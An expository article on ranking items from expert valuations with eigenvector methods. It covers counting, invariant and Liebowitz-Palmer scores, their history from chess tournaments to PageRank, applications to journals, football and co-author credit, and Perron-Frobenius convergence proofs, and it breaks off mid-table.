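# Ranking items from expert valuations with eigenvectors

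## What it means to rank items by expert valuations

Ranking items by expert valuations means turning many experts' numbers for a set of items into one set of scores. The experts disagree, so some rule has to combine their numbers, and the simplest is to add them up. In eigenvector methods, an expert's influence on the result depends on the result itself, so a vote from an expert who scores well counts for more. This definition is circular, and much of the theory concerns when it has exactly one solution. Bibliometricians and economists have ranked journals this way, Google has ranked web pages, and mathematicians have ranked football teams.

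### The valuation matrix

*A ranking method based on handicaps* (Demange, 2014) states the problem in general form. Each of m experts gives each of the n items to be ranked a valuation, a number that is larger the better the expert thinks the item is. These numbers form the valuation matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is expert j's valuation of item i. The basic theory assumes that every entry is positive, because zeros cause complications.

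A ranking method takes this matrix and returns a nonnegative score for each item. Only the ratios between scores matter, so (4, 3, 3) and (40, 30, 30) are the same ranking, and scores are usually scaled to sum to 1. An item with a score of 0.40 is twice as good as one with 0.20, whereas an ordinary ranking gives only the order. Demange concedes that "ranking" may be the wrong word for such scores, but the usage is standard.

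The ratios between valuations must also be meaningful. If an expert gives one item a 6 and another a 3, the method treats the first as twice as good. Ranks from 1 to n don't have meaningful ratios, because an item ranked second isn't necessarily twice as good as one ranked fourth.

The experts vary by application. When the items are journals, the journals can also be the experts, which is the peer setting. Journal j's valuation of journal i can then be the average number of references to i per article in j, on the premise that a citation is a vote in favour.

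Dividing a city's budget is a different case. Each representative proposes shares for transport, sanitation, education and so on. The items are the budget headings, the experts are the representatives, and the final scores are the shares the city pays out. The representatives have no rows in the matrix, so they don't receive scores.

In a chess tournament, the entry for player i against player j is the number of points i took from j, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. This is also an example of the peer setting, since a player in effect votes for an opponent by losing to him.

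### Counting votes

Suppose three peers, A, B and C, value one another and themselves, as journals do when their articles cite earlier articles in the same journal.

| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C | Row sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 0.40 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 0.30 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 | 0.30 |

The last two columns show the results of the counting method, which divides each row sum by the sum of all the entries, here 40. A ranks first, and B and C tie.

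If C doubles all its valuations, its column changes from 5, 6, 9 to 10, 12, 18, but the proportions stay the same. The row sums become 21, 18 and 21, and the scores become 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. C now ties with A, although no expert has changed any comparison. C already had the most influence in the original table, because its valuations added up to 20, half of all the votes, while A's and B's added up to 10 each.

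Whether this is a fault depends on what the column totals represent. If the experts are electoral districts, the items are parties and the valuations are votes, the counting method gives every voter equal weight, and a district with high turnout has more influence because more people voted there. With citations, though, reference lists are longer in some fields than in others, and few people would want a journal to gain influence because its authors write long bibliographies. The problem is worse on the web, where a page's owner can add links at will. Column normalisation corrects this by dividing each expert's valuations by their sum. Budget proposals don't need the correction, because the shares in each already sum to 1.

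### Weighting a vote by the voter's score

Equalising the experts' totals still gives every expert the same weight. In the table, this leaves B and C tied at 12 points, although 9 of C's points come from C itself. B gets 6 points from C and 3 from A, the peer with the highest score, and A gives B three times as many points as it gives C. If A's high score is a reason to trust A's judgement, B should rank above C.

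One way to do this is to use the counting scores as expert weights. A's new total is 0.40 × 6 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.30 × 5 = 5.4. The same calculation gives 3.9 for B and 3.7 for C. Scaled to sum to 1, the scores are 0.415, 0.300 and 0.285, so B and C are no longer tied.

But these scores were calculated with the old weights, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so to be consistent we need another round with the new scores as weights. That round gives 0.422, 0.300 and 0.278. A's score rises by 0.015 in the first round, 0.006 in the second and 0.003 in the third, so the scores are converging. They converge to a set of scores that stays the same when used as weights. In the peer setting, eigenvector methods use that set as the ranking. Each item's score is proportional to the sum of the valuations it receives, each multiplied by the score of the expert who gave it.

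In Demange's framework, nearly all the well-known methods score an item by a weighted sum of its valuations, and they differ in how they set the weights. The counting method gives every expert the same weight. The self-referring methods set an expert's weight equal to that expert's score as an item. This assumes that a good item is also a good judge, which is plausible for chess players but less so for web pages, since a page with a useful list of links may be one that nobody cites. Demange therefore treats the assumption as suitable only in some settings. The self-referring methods also can't be applied directly to the city budget, because the representatives have no scores to use as weights.

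### Eigenvectors and eigenvalues

The calculation above multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers. For each row, it sums the entries, weighted by the numbers in the list. For most lists, the result has different proportions from the original. A list that keeps its proportions, as the scores must, is called an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which the multiplication scales it is its eigenvalue.

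For example, two peers might have valuations in rows (3, 2) and (1, 2). Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (5, 3), which is not a multiple of (1, 1), so (1, 1) is not an eigenvector. Multiplying it by (2, 1) gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1, 1 × 2 + 2 × 1) = (8, 4), which is four times (2, 1), so (2, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4. Scaling (2, 1) to sum to 1 gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The counting method would give 5/8 and 3/8.

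To find the eigenvector without guessing, write x and y for the two scores and λ for the unknown factor:

3x + 2y = λx

x + 2y = λy

The first line gives 2y = (λ − 3)x and the second gives x = (λ − 2)y. Combining them gives (λ − 3)(λ − 2) = 2, or λ² − 5λ + 4 = 0, so λ is 4 or 1. The value 4 gives (2, 1) again. The value 1 gives the eigenvector (1, −1), which is useless as a ranking because one of the scores is negative.

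Larger matrices have more eigenvalues, some of which may be complex, so nothing so far guarantees that a usable eigenvector exists or is unique. If all the matrix's entries are positive, the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that exactly one eigenvector, up to scale, has only positive entries, and that it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Repeatedly multiplying a positive vector by the matrix brings it closer to this eigenvector's direction. Starting from (1, 1), the small matrix produces (5, 3), then (21, 11), then (85, 43), and the ratio between the two numbers goes from 1.67 to 1.91 to 1.98, approaching 2.

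### Where the idea came from

The idea began in chess. In 1873 the Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed a second pass over the tournament table, in which each player collects the points of the opponents he beat and half the points of those with whom he drew. Landau (1915), in *Über Preisverteilung bei Spielturnieren* ("On the distribution of prizes in game tournaments"), shows how this can go wrong with three players. A beats B and draws with C, and B beats C, so the points are 1½, 1 and ½. The second pass gives 1¼, ½ and ¾. C now stands above B, although a win over B counted for twice as much as a win over C in that pass. A third pass puts B ahead of C again, and a fifth reverses them once more. Vigna (2019), in *Spectral Ranking*, recounts that Edmund Landau objected in 1895 that the order depends on the number of passes. Landau proposed to treat the players' qualities as unknowns and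 to require that each player's total, weighted by the opponents' qualities, be proportional to his own quality. This is the eigenvector equation, and for these three players it gives about 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26, with B ahead of C.

Landau's first note does not contain the word "eigenvalue", and, as Sinn and Ziegler (2022) point out in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank*, it does not address whether the solution is unique. The tools for that came later, with Oskar Perron's theorem of 1907 and Georg Frobenius's extension of 1912. Landau then used them to show that the equation determines the scores uniquely unless the players split into two groups in which everyone in one group beat everyone in the other. He also argued against using his own method to share out prize money. In his counterexample, A beats B and takes almost every point from C. B's share of the money is close to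 one sixth if B draws with C but close to nothing if B beats C, so a player could do better by not winning.

Others rediscovered the equation without knowing of Landau. Franceschet (2010), in *PageRank*, describes how the sociologist John Seeley in 1949 studied children who chose one another as companions. Seeley argued that a child's popularity should depend on the popularity of those who chose him, and so on in an "indefinitely repeated reflection". He also normalised the choices so that every child hands out the same total. Teh-Hsing Wei's Cambridge thesis of 1952 repeated Landau's work on tournaments, and the statistician Maurice Kendall made it known in 1955, continuing the passes towards their limit. In Kendall's example of six players, the player who is last on points rises to third after three passes because he beat the winner. Keener (1993), in *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem and the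 Ranking of Football Teams*, reports that a prominent American football coach still suggested stopping early, choosing the national champion by what amounts to Gelbfuhs's second pass.

Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin applied the idea to journals in 1976. They divided the citations a journal receives by the references it gives, so their score measures influence per reference and does not favor large journals. In 1977 Thomas Saaty used the eigenvector on tables in which a person judges how many times better one option is than another, which extended the method to decisions where the judge is not one of the items being ranked. Sergey Brin and Larry Page applied it to the web in 1998 with PageRank, which splits each page's vote equally among its links and adds damping, a small uniform vote that keeps the answer unique. The sociologist Leo Katz had used a device closely related to damping in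 1953. Sinn and Ziegler work through the three-page example in Google's patent, without damping. Page A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The scores are 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. B receives half of A's vote (0.2), C receives the other half and all of B's (0.4), and A receives all of C's (0.4).

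## How to compute the invariant ranking

In the peer setting, the invariant method gives scores that stay the same when we multiply them by the column-normalised matrix. We compute them in four steps.

1. Fill in the valuation matrix, having decided what an entry measures.
2. Divide each column by its sum, which gives a new matrix P.
3. Find scores r with r = Pr, which means that rᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼrⱼ for every item i.
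4. Divide the scores by their sum so that they add up to 1.

Step 3 omits the factor λ from the general eigenvector equation because the Perron eigenvalue of P is always 1. Each column of P adds up to 1, so multiplying by P moves points between items without changing their total.

### What an entry measures

The ranking of journals starts from the number of citations from journal j to journal i over some period. Pinski and Narin (1976), in *Citation Influence for Journal Aggregates of Scientific Publications*, used the references that journals gave in 1973. König, Stern and Tol (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors*, counted only citations made in 2019 to articles from the preceding five years.

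An entry can be the total number of citations or, as in Demange's version, the average per citing article. The choice doesn't affect the invariant scores, because averaging divides all of column j by the same number, which step 2 cancels. Dividing by the number of articles in the cited journal does change the scores, because it alters the proportions within each column.

An item's weight also depends on which other items are ranked with it. For example, the *Journal of Chemical Physics* gets one weight among chemistry journals and another among physics journals. When Pinski and Narin grouped journals by field, they expected chemical physics to rank between physics and chemistry, but it ranked above both. They attribute this to the group being small and dominated by one large, influential journal, while the other two groups mix journals of very different quality. They warn against interpreting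 differences between fields as differences in quality.

### Solving the equations

In the example with peers A, B and C, the columns add up to 10, 10 and 20. Dividing by these sums gives P:

| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |

Write a, b and c for the three scores. The equations are:

a = 0.6a + 0.5b + 0.25c

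b = 0.3a + 0.3b + 0.3c

c = 0.1a + 0.2b + 0.45c

Any one of the three equations follows from the other two, so we drop the third and use a + b + c = 1 instead. The second equation then gives b = 0.3. Putting b = 0.3 and c = 0.7 − a into the first gives 0.4a = 0.15 + 0.25(0.7 − a), or 0.65a = 0.325. The scores are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

With hundreds of items it is easier to multiply repeatedly. Start from equal scores and apply P until the numbers settle:

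| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| 1 | 0.4500 | 0.3000 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.4825 | 0.3000 | 0.2175 |
| 3 | 0.4939 | 0.3000 | 0.2061 |
| 6 | 0.4997 | 0.3000 | 0.2003 |

The first round averages the three normalised columns, which gives the same result as the counting method when every expert has one vote. Later rounds weight each expert's column by that expert's score from the previous round. After the first round, each round shrinks the distance between A's score and 0.5 to 35% of its previous size. The starting scores don't affect the limit, by the Perron-Frobenius theorem.

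Pinski and Narin also started from equal weights, but they repeatedly squared the matrix instead of multiplying round by round. Six squarings give its 64th power, which they found was usually enough for three decimal places. In the example, three squarings give P⁸, whose columns are all 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 to three decimals, so any column can serve as the ranking.

König and colleagues ranked 319 economics journals by repeated multiplication. They started from the ordinary impact factors (the average number of citations per article), and 20 rounds were sufficient. To measure the uncertainty in the scores, they redrew the sample of articles many times and recomputed the ranking for each draw. These recomputations started from the scores they already had, so 10 rounds were enough. They had to leave out a few journals that cited the others very little, because a redrawn sample could contain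 no citations from them, which made the algorithm crash.

We also have to decide whether to keep the items' valuations of themselves in the matrix. If we replace the diagonal entries 6, 3 and 9 in the example with zeros, the columns add up to 4, 7 and 11, and the invariant scores become 0.385, 0.404 and 0.212. B overtakes A and wins, mainly because B now gets three quarters of A's vote, up from three tenths. Slutzki and Volij (2002), in *Scoring of Web Pages and Tournaments*, set the diagonal to zero for sports, where nobody plays against themselves, and for web pages, where one may want to ignore a page's links to itself. They advise keeping the diagonal for journals.

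### Journals of different sizes

A journal that publishes more articles gives authors more to cite. Pinski and Narin therefore defined three measures, which Selby (2024) restates in modern notation in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*. Let Cᵢⱼ be the number of citations from journal j to journal i, Rⱼ the number of references journal j gives, and nⱼ the number of articles it publishes.

The influence weight wᵢ is the number of citations i receives, each multiplied by the weight of the citing journal, per reference that i gives:

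wᵢ = (Σⱼ Cᵢⱼwⱼ) / Rᵢ

The total influence is tᵢ = wᵢRᵢ. Substituting wⱼ = tⱼ/Rⱼ into the definition gives tᵢ = Σⱼ (Cᵢⱼ/Rⱼ)tⱼ, which is r = Pr. Total influence is therefore the invariant score, up to scale, and Selby points out that it is also PageRank without damping. Dividing by the number of articles gives the influence per publication, uᵢ = tᵢ/nᵢ, which satisfies its own version of the equation:

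uᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ (Cᵢⱼ/Rⱼ) nⱼuⱼ

To see how the three can disagree, suppose the entries in the original table are in hundreds of citations, and A publishes 100 articles, B 40 and C 50. Pinski and Narin scale the weights so that their average, weighted by each journal's number of references, is 1.

| Item | References given | Articles | Influence weight | Influence per article | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
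| A | 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| B | 1,000 | 40 | 1.2 | 30 | 1,200 |
| C | 2,000 | 50 | 0.4 | 16 | 800 |

The last column has the familiar proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but B has the most influence per article. We must divide by article counts last. If we instead divide each row by the journal's article count first and then normalise, the scores are 0.280, 0.446 and 0.274. Dividing last and scaling the influence per article to sum to 1 gives 0.303, 0.455 and 0.242.

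The same pattern holds for the four physics journals that Pinski and Narin compare for 1973. *Physical Review Letters* had the highest influence weight, 3.42, and its papers averaged 11 references. *Reviews of Modern Physics* had a weight of only 2.10, but its papers averaged 117 references, so its influence per publication was 246, against 38 for *Physical Review Letters*. It published just 18 papers that year, while *Physical Review* published 3,648 and had by far the largest total influence, although its weight was the lowest of the four. A library choosing subscriptions and a committee judging a single paper need different measures, and for the committee, even influence per publication mostly reflects how long the papers are.

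### The Liebowitz-Palmer variant

The Liebowitz-Palmer method skips step 2 and solves λr = πr, where π is the unmodified valuation matrix. Demange names it after two economists who used an approximation of it in 1984 to rank economics journals. Repeated multiplication works too, but the scores grow with each round, so we have to rescale them.

In the example, the Perron eigenvalue is about 12.74 and the scores are 0.426, 0.300 and 0.274. The table compares the three methods before and after C doubles all its valuations.

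| Method | Original scores (A, B, C) | After C doubles its column |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.400, 0.300, 0.300 | 0.350, 0.300, 0.350 |
| Liebowitz-Palmer | 0.426, 0.300, 0.274 | 0.345, 0.300, 0.355 |
| Invariant | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 |

B scores 0.300 throughout because every expert gives B exactly 30% of its points, so weighting the experts differently can't change B's share. The other scores change a lot. Under the Liebowitz-Palmer method, an expert's influence is its score multiplied by its column total. C has the lowest score in the original table, but its total of 20 is twice the others', so it supplies 43% of the weighted points. After the doubling it supplies 69%, and since it gives itself 45% of its points, it ranks first. Under the invariant method, C supplies 20% in both cases.

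Pinski and Narin divided by references partly because biochemists list many and astronomers few. The Liebowitz-Palmer method, which skips this division, is the better choice where the column totals mean something, for instance when they count people. Without the division, it also matters whether the entries are total citations or averages per citing article, because nothing cancels the article counts.

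### Two ways to read the scores

Each item's score is also its expert weight, so the ranking in the example is a weighted average of the three normalised columns, with weights of 0.5 for A's column, 0.3 for B's and 0.2 for C's. A's score of 0.5 is the sum of 0.30 from its own column, 0.15 from B's and 0.05 from C's.

Selby describes an imaginary PhD student who opens a random journal in the library, picks one of its references at random, goes to the journal it cites, and repeats this indefinitely. A journal's invariant score is also the share of time the student spends in it. Suppose a hundred such students are reading, 50 in A, 30 in B and 20 in C. At the next step, 30 of A's readers stay in A, 15 move to B and 5 move to C. Of B's readers, 15 move to A, 9 stay and 6 move to C. Of C's readers, 5 move to A, 6 move to B and 9 stay. The totals are again 50, 30 and 20. In 1978 Nancy Geller described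 the Pinski-Narin measure this way, as the long-run distribution of a Markov chain (a process in which the next step depends only on the current position).

This interpretation explains column normalisation, because the student picks one reference whether the list has ten entries or two hundred. It doesn't apply directly to the Liebowitz-Palmer method, where the columns are not probabilities.

The random walk is a poor description of a sports tournament. Slutzki and Volij give an example with four players and six games:

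| Player | Beat | Lost to | Invariant | Fair-bets | Liebowitz-Palmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | c | 0.308 | 0.4 | 0.321 |
| b | c, d | a | 0.231 | 0.3 | 0.283 |
| c | a | b, d | 0.308 | 0.2 | 0.230 |
| d | c | a, b | 0.154 | 0.1 | 0.165 |

The invariant method ties c, who won once and lost twice, with a, who won twice and lost once. Player a lost only to c, so c gets all of a's vote, while a gets only half of d's. The fair-bets method corrects this by dividing each player's invariant score by their number of losses, which gives Pinski and Narin's influence weight. The name comes from a bet on a player that pays the opponent's score for each win and costs the player's own score for each loss. With the fair-bets scores, gains equal costs for every player. For example, in units of 0.1, a's two wins pay 3 + 1 and its one loss costs 4.

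Slutzki and Volij argue that a page's references to other pages shouldn't count against it, since they don't reduce the number of links it receives. A loss in a game should count against the player, however, because it is a win he didn't get. They also defend each choice with axioms.

### Choosing entries for football scores

Keener's rankings of American college football teams show how much the result depends on step 1. The top division had 106 teams and about 570 games a season, so most pairs of teams never played each other. Keener divides each team's row by the number of games it played, so that a team can't improve its score just by playing more often. He then uses the Liebowitz-Palmer equation without normalising the columns.

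One choice of matrix entry is the chess score, which is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. This works for baseball, where teams meet many times in a season. In football they usually meet once, and a lopsided win counts the same as a narrow one. A team without a win also has a score of zero, so beating it adds nothing and lowers the winner's average.

The next option is to split one point between the teams in proportion to the points they scored. A 3–0 win then earns the full point, although the teams were evenly matched. Adding 1 to each team's points before calculating the shares fixes that, and gives the winner of a 3–0 game 4/5. But a strong team now has a reason to run up the score against a weak one. Keener's answer is to pass the smoothed share x through a function that rises steeply near ½ and flattens towards the ends:

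h(x) = ½ + ½ sgn(x − ½) √|2x − 1|

Here sgn is +1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The winner's entry under each rule is:

| Result | Win or loss | Share of points | Smoothed share | Keener's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.887 |
| 21–14 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| 42–14 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.741 | 0.847 |
| 63–14 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.810 | 0.894 |

With the smoothed share, a 21–14 win gains about 31% as much over a tie as a 63–14 win does. With h, it gains about 55% as much, so winning matters more and the margin matters less. However, h also undoes part of the smoothing for a 3–0 win, which again earns close to a full point.

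After some years of posting these rankings, Keener found that coaches and fans objected to them. A strong team with a weak schedule couldn't rank highly, because every entry is multiplied by the opponent's score and there is a limit to what a team can earn from weak opponents. Meanwhile, teams that had lost more games than they won against strong opponents often appeared in the top 25. Keener didn't regard either as a mathematical defect, and he thought that some of the losing teams really were very good. Since coaches were unlikely to change their schedules to suit his formula, he changed the formula to

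rᵢ = (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ f(eᵢⱼrⱼ)

where nᵢ is now the number of games i played, and eᵢⱼ measures the result. It is 1 for a tie and about 2.4 for the winner of a 42–14 game. The function f rises from 0 towards 1, so a team can earn at most one point per game, either by doing well against a good team or by crushing a bad one. The equation is no longer linear, but the procedure is still to start from positive scores and substitute repeatedly. Keener proved that this leads to a unique answer if f bends downwards throughout and f(0) is positive, so that a team earns something for turning up. The f he settled on after much experimenting meets neither condition exactly, though it comes close enough for the iteration to converge.

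In the 1989 season, Fresno State won ten games and lost one. The linear method with h ranked it 48th, and the nonlinear method ranked it 20th. Houston, with nine wins and two losses, rose from 15th under the linear method to first under the nonlinear one, though the only press poll that ranked it placed it 14th. The linear method ranked Southern California first, and both polls chose Miami. Keener argued for the nonlinear method on the grounds that it annoyed fewer people, but it did slightly worse when he counted upsets, games in which the loser ranks above the winner. It had 110 upsets, compared with 102 for the linear method.

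### Dividing credit among co-authors

The invariant method also suits small groups whose members judge one another. Kułakowski and Szybowski (2024), in *My part is bigger than yours*, took up the question of how to divide credit for a paper when a university began to pay rewards according to each author's percentage contribution. They have each co-author compare the contributions in pairs, whereas usually one author proposes the split. They turn each co-author's comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and these shares form one column of P. The invariant scores are the final split. This assumes that whoever did more of the work knows more about who did what.

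In one of Kułakowski and Szybowski's examples, four of five co-authors give the fifth between 58% and 70% of the credit, while the fifth keeps only 13% and gives 67% to the second. A plain average of the five opinions gives the fifth 0.546 and the second 0.187. When each co-author's opinion is weighted by that co-author's own final share, the fifth drops to 0.432 and the second rises to 0.334. Kułakowski and Szybowski note that the fifth remains first despite his own wishes, so the majority still limits him. However, 0.288 of the second's 0.334 comes from the fifth's opinion alone.

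In another example, two of five co-authors each give the other 9/13 of the credit and 1/13 to everyone else, including themselves. The other three rate everybody equally. Kułakowski and Szybowski report that the pair get 0.222 each under the plain average and 0.226 under their method, which makes mutual support look almost harmless. But the columns of the three neutral co-authors are filled with ones, so they add up to 5 instead of 1. This gives these three five times the weight they should have and hides most of the effect. With 1/5 in each of those entries, each of the pair gets 0.274 under the plain average and 0.317 under the invariant method.

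Kułakowski and Szybowski also try a geometric version, in which a co-author's score is the product of the shares he receives, each raised to the power of the giver's weight. The equations are then nonlinear, and repeated substitution can fail to converge. In their tests on 100,000 random matrices for each group size, repeated substitution found a solution in 92.5% of cases with two experts, 97.6% with five, and all but two cases with ten. When it fails, they use slower general-purpose optimisation routines.

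## When a ranking exists and is the only one

In the example with peers A, B and C, repeated multiplication settled on scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For other matrices it may never settle, or it may settle on scores that depend on the starting scores. The Perron-Frobenius theorem gives conditions under which exactly one set of scores exists, and a slightly stronger condition under which repeated multiplication finds it.

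### What the theorem guarantees

Perron's version covers positive matrices, in which every expert gives every item a valuation above zero. Such a matrix has a positive eigenvalue λ, the Perron eigenvalue, which is larger than the absolute value of any other eigenvalue. Its eigenvector has only positive entries and is unique up to scale, and no other eigenvector has only nonnegative entries. Repeatedly multiplying any nonnegative starting scores that are not all zero by the matrix, and rescaling, converges to this eigenvector.

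Frobenius extended this to irreducible matrices, which may contain zeros as long as a chain of nonzero valuations links every item to every other. The scores still exist, are all positive, and are unique. However, other eigenvalues can now be as large as λ in absolute value, and repeated multiplication can then cycle instead of converging.

A matrix is primitive if some power of it has only positive entries. Primitive matrices are irreducible, and all of Perron's guarantees hold again for them, including convergence.

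| Matrix | All scores positive | Unique | Repeated multiplication converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Primitive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irreducible | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Any nonnegative | Not always | Not always | Not always |

If a matrix is only known to be nonnegative, the theorem guarantees only an eigenvector without negative entries. Its eigenvalue can be 0, although Keener says it is positive. For example, the matrix for a tournament with a single game has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and its only eigenvalue is 0. This can't happen after column normalisation, because 1 is then always an eigenvalue.

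The theorem is more than a century old, but its first proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, is recent. Cipollina, Karatarakis and Wiedijk (2025) needed about 5,400 lines for it in *Formalized Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines*.

### A proof for column-normalised matrices

The proof for positive matrices whose columns sum to 1 is short. Here is the matrix P from the example again, with the smallest entry of each row listed in the last column.

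| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C | Row minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Every expert gives A at least 0.25 of a vote, B at least 0.30 and C at least 0.10. So the experts agree on 0.65 of each vote, and they can differ only in how they distribute the other 0.35. Subtracting the row minima from every column leaves a matrix Q of these differing parts:

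| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

In general, let mᵢ be the minimum of row i and s the sum of the minima, so that Pᵢⱼ = mᵢ + Qᵢⱼ and every column of Q sums to 1 − s. If x is any list of nonnegative scores that sum to 1, then

(Px)ᵢ = mᵢ + Σⱼ Qᵢⱼxⱼ

The first term doesn't depend on x. If we multiply two different lists x and y by P, this term cancels from the difference between the results, and only Q matters. Measure the distance between two lists as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Then

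Σᵢ |(Px)ᵢ − (Py)ᵢ| ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ|xⱼ − yⱼ| = (1 − s) Σⱼ |xⱼ − yⱼ|

Each multiplication by P therefore reduces the distance between any two lists of scores to at most 1 − s times its previous value. In the example, this shrinking factor is 1 − (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10) = 0.35.

If two different lists both stayed the same when multiplied by P, the distance between them would stay the same too. But multiplying by P shrinks that distance, so there is at most one solution.

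To show that a ranking exists, we start from any scores and keep multiplying by P. Each step between rounds is at most 1 − s times as long as the one before, so the total length of the remaining steps is finite and falls towards zero. The scores therefore approach a limit r, and r = Pr. Since r = m + Qr, each score is at least its row minimum, and all the scores are positive. We could have said before calculating anything that A's score is at least 0.25, B's at least 0.30 and C's at least 0.10.

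The argument goes back to the probabilist Wolfgang Doeblin, and the sum of the row minima is known as the Doeblin coefficient. *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures* (Makur and Singh, 2023) lists its properties. It is 1 only if all the experts have the same column, in which case one round is enough, and 0 only if every row contains a zero. The uniqueness argument therefore needs only one item that every expert values above zero, rather than a positive matrix, although other items may then score zero.

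### How fast the scores settle

In the example, the errors after the first round fall at exactly the rate of the shrinking factor:

| Round | A's score | Distance from 0.5 | Ratio to previous distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3333 | 0.1667 | |
| 1 | 0.4500 | 0.0500 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4825 | 0.0175 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.4939 | 0.0061 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.4979 | 0.0021 | 0.35 |

The eigenvalues of P explain the pattern. Multiplying (1, 0, −1) by P gives (0.35, 0, −0.35), so 0.35 is an eigenvalue. Another is 1, and the three must add up to 1.35, the sum of the diagonal entries, so the third is 0. The first round removes the part of the error that belongs to the eigenvalue 0, which leaves B's score exact and A's too low by as much as C's is too high. Each later round multiplies the error by 0.35.

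The second-largest eigenvalue sets the long-run speed, and the shrinking factor is an upper limit on its absolute value that we can read off the matrix. The two usually differ, and the gap can be large. *What Is the Perron–Frobenius Theorem*, a 2021 article, gives an example with a 4×4 magic square, in which every row and column adds up to 34. Dividing by 34 makes it column-normalised, and all four items tie at 0.25. The row minima are 2, 5, 6 and 1, so the shrinking factor is 20/34, or 0.59. This guarantees an error of no more than about 0.02 after eight rounds. The actual error is 0.00003, because the second-largest eigenvalue is only 0.26 in absolute value.

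Other proofs give weaker limits. *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (Biswas, 2022) presents one that Markov used in 1906, a year before Perron's theorem. In the layout used here, the proof tracks the gap between the largest and smallest entries in each row of P, P², P³ and so on. Each multiplication reduces the gap by a factor of at most 1 − 2p, where p is the smallest entry in P. In the example p is 0.1, so the factor is 0.8. Guaranteeing a thousandfold reduction takes 31 multiplications with this factor, but 7 with a factor of 0.35.

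Comparing the columns two at a time can give a better limit than comparing them all at once. The pairwise method adds up the smaller of the two entries in each row for every pair of columns, then takes the lowest total. *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compares the approaches using a bunny that hops around a 3×3 grid of bushes. Each minute it stays put or moves to a neighbouring bush, with every option equally likely. The same example can describe nine peers who each split a vote equally between themselves and their neighbours. The scores are 5/33 for the centre, 4/33 for each edge and 3/33 for each corner.

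Every row of this matrix contains a zero, so the row minima of P give no shrinking. In P², which covers two rounds, the smallest entry in the centre's row is 9/80, which guarantees an error below 0.01 after 78 rounds. Taking the columns of P² two at a time raises 9/80 to 1/3 and lowers the number of rounds to 24. Jiang and colleagues calculate from the eigenvalues that 6 rounds are enough, but only for the probability of finding the bunny at the centre when it starts there. For an arbitrary start, the relevant eigenvalue is 0.702, so a hundredfold reduction takes about 13 rounds.

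### From normalised matrices to any positive matrix

The Liebowitz-Palmer method doesn't normalise the columns, so the proof above doesn't apply to it directly. We can still use it after a rescaling that makes the columns sum to 1. The rescaling requires a left eigenvector, which is a list ℓ that keeps its proportions when we multiply down the columns instead of across the rows:

Σᵢ ℓᵢπᵢⱼ = λℓⱼ

For a column-normalised matrix, ℓ is (1, 1, …, 1) with λ = 1, because each column sums to 1. For other matrices, we first have to show that a positive ℓ exists.

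Multiplying a positive list x by the matrix and dividing each entry of the result by the corresponding entry of x gives one ratio per item. If x is an eigenvector, all these ratios are equal. For the matrix with rows (3, 2) and (1, 2), the list (1, 1) gives the product (5, 3), so the ratios are 5 and 3. Using (5, 3) as the next list gives the product (21, 11) and ratios of 4.20 and 3.67, and using (21, 11) gives ratios of 4.05 and 3.91. The ratios approach the eigenvalue 4, one from above and the other from below.

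Now choose x so that its smallest ratio is as large as possible, and call that ratio λ. If some other ratio were larger than λ, then πx − λx would have no negative entries and at least one positive entry. Multiplying it by a positive matrix would make all its entries positive, so all the ratios of πx would be above λ, contradicting the choice of λ. All the ratios of x therefore equal λ, and x is a positive eigenvector. The same argument with rows and columns exchanged gives ℓ. It is not obvious that a best x exists, because the smallest ratio can jump when an entry of x reaches zero. Cipollina and colleagues proved a weaker form of continuity that still guarantees a maximum.

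With ℓ in hand, define

Pᵢⱼ = ℓᵢπᵢⱼ / (λℓⱼ)

The equation for ℓ makes every column of P sum to 1. Since all of P's entries are also positive, P has exactly one list of scores r. Dividing each rᵢ by ℓᵢ gives the eigenvector of the original matrix.

For the three peers, λ is 12.74 and ℓ is proportional to (1, 1.174, 3.219). The rescaled matrix is:

| Item | Valued by A | Valued by B | Valued by C |
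|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.471 | 0.334 | 0.122 |
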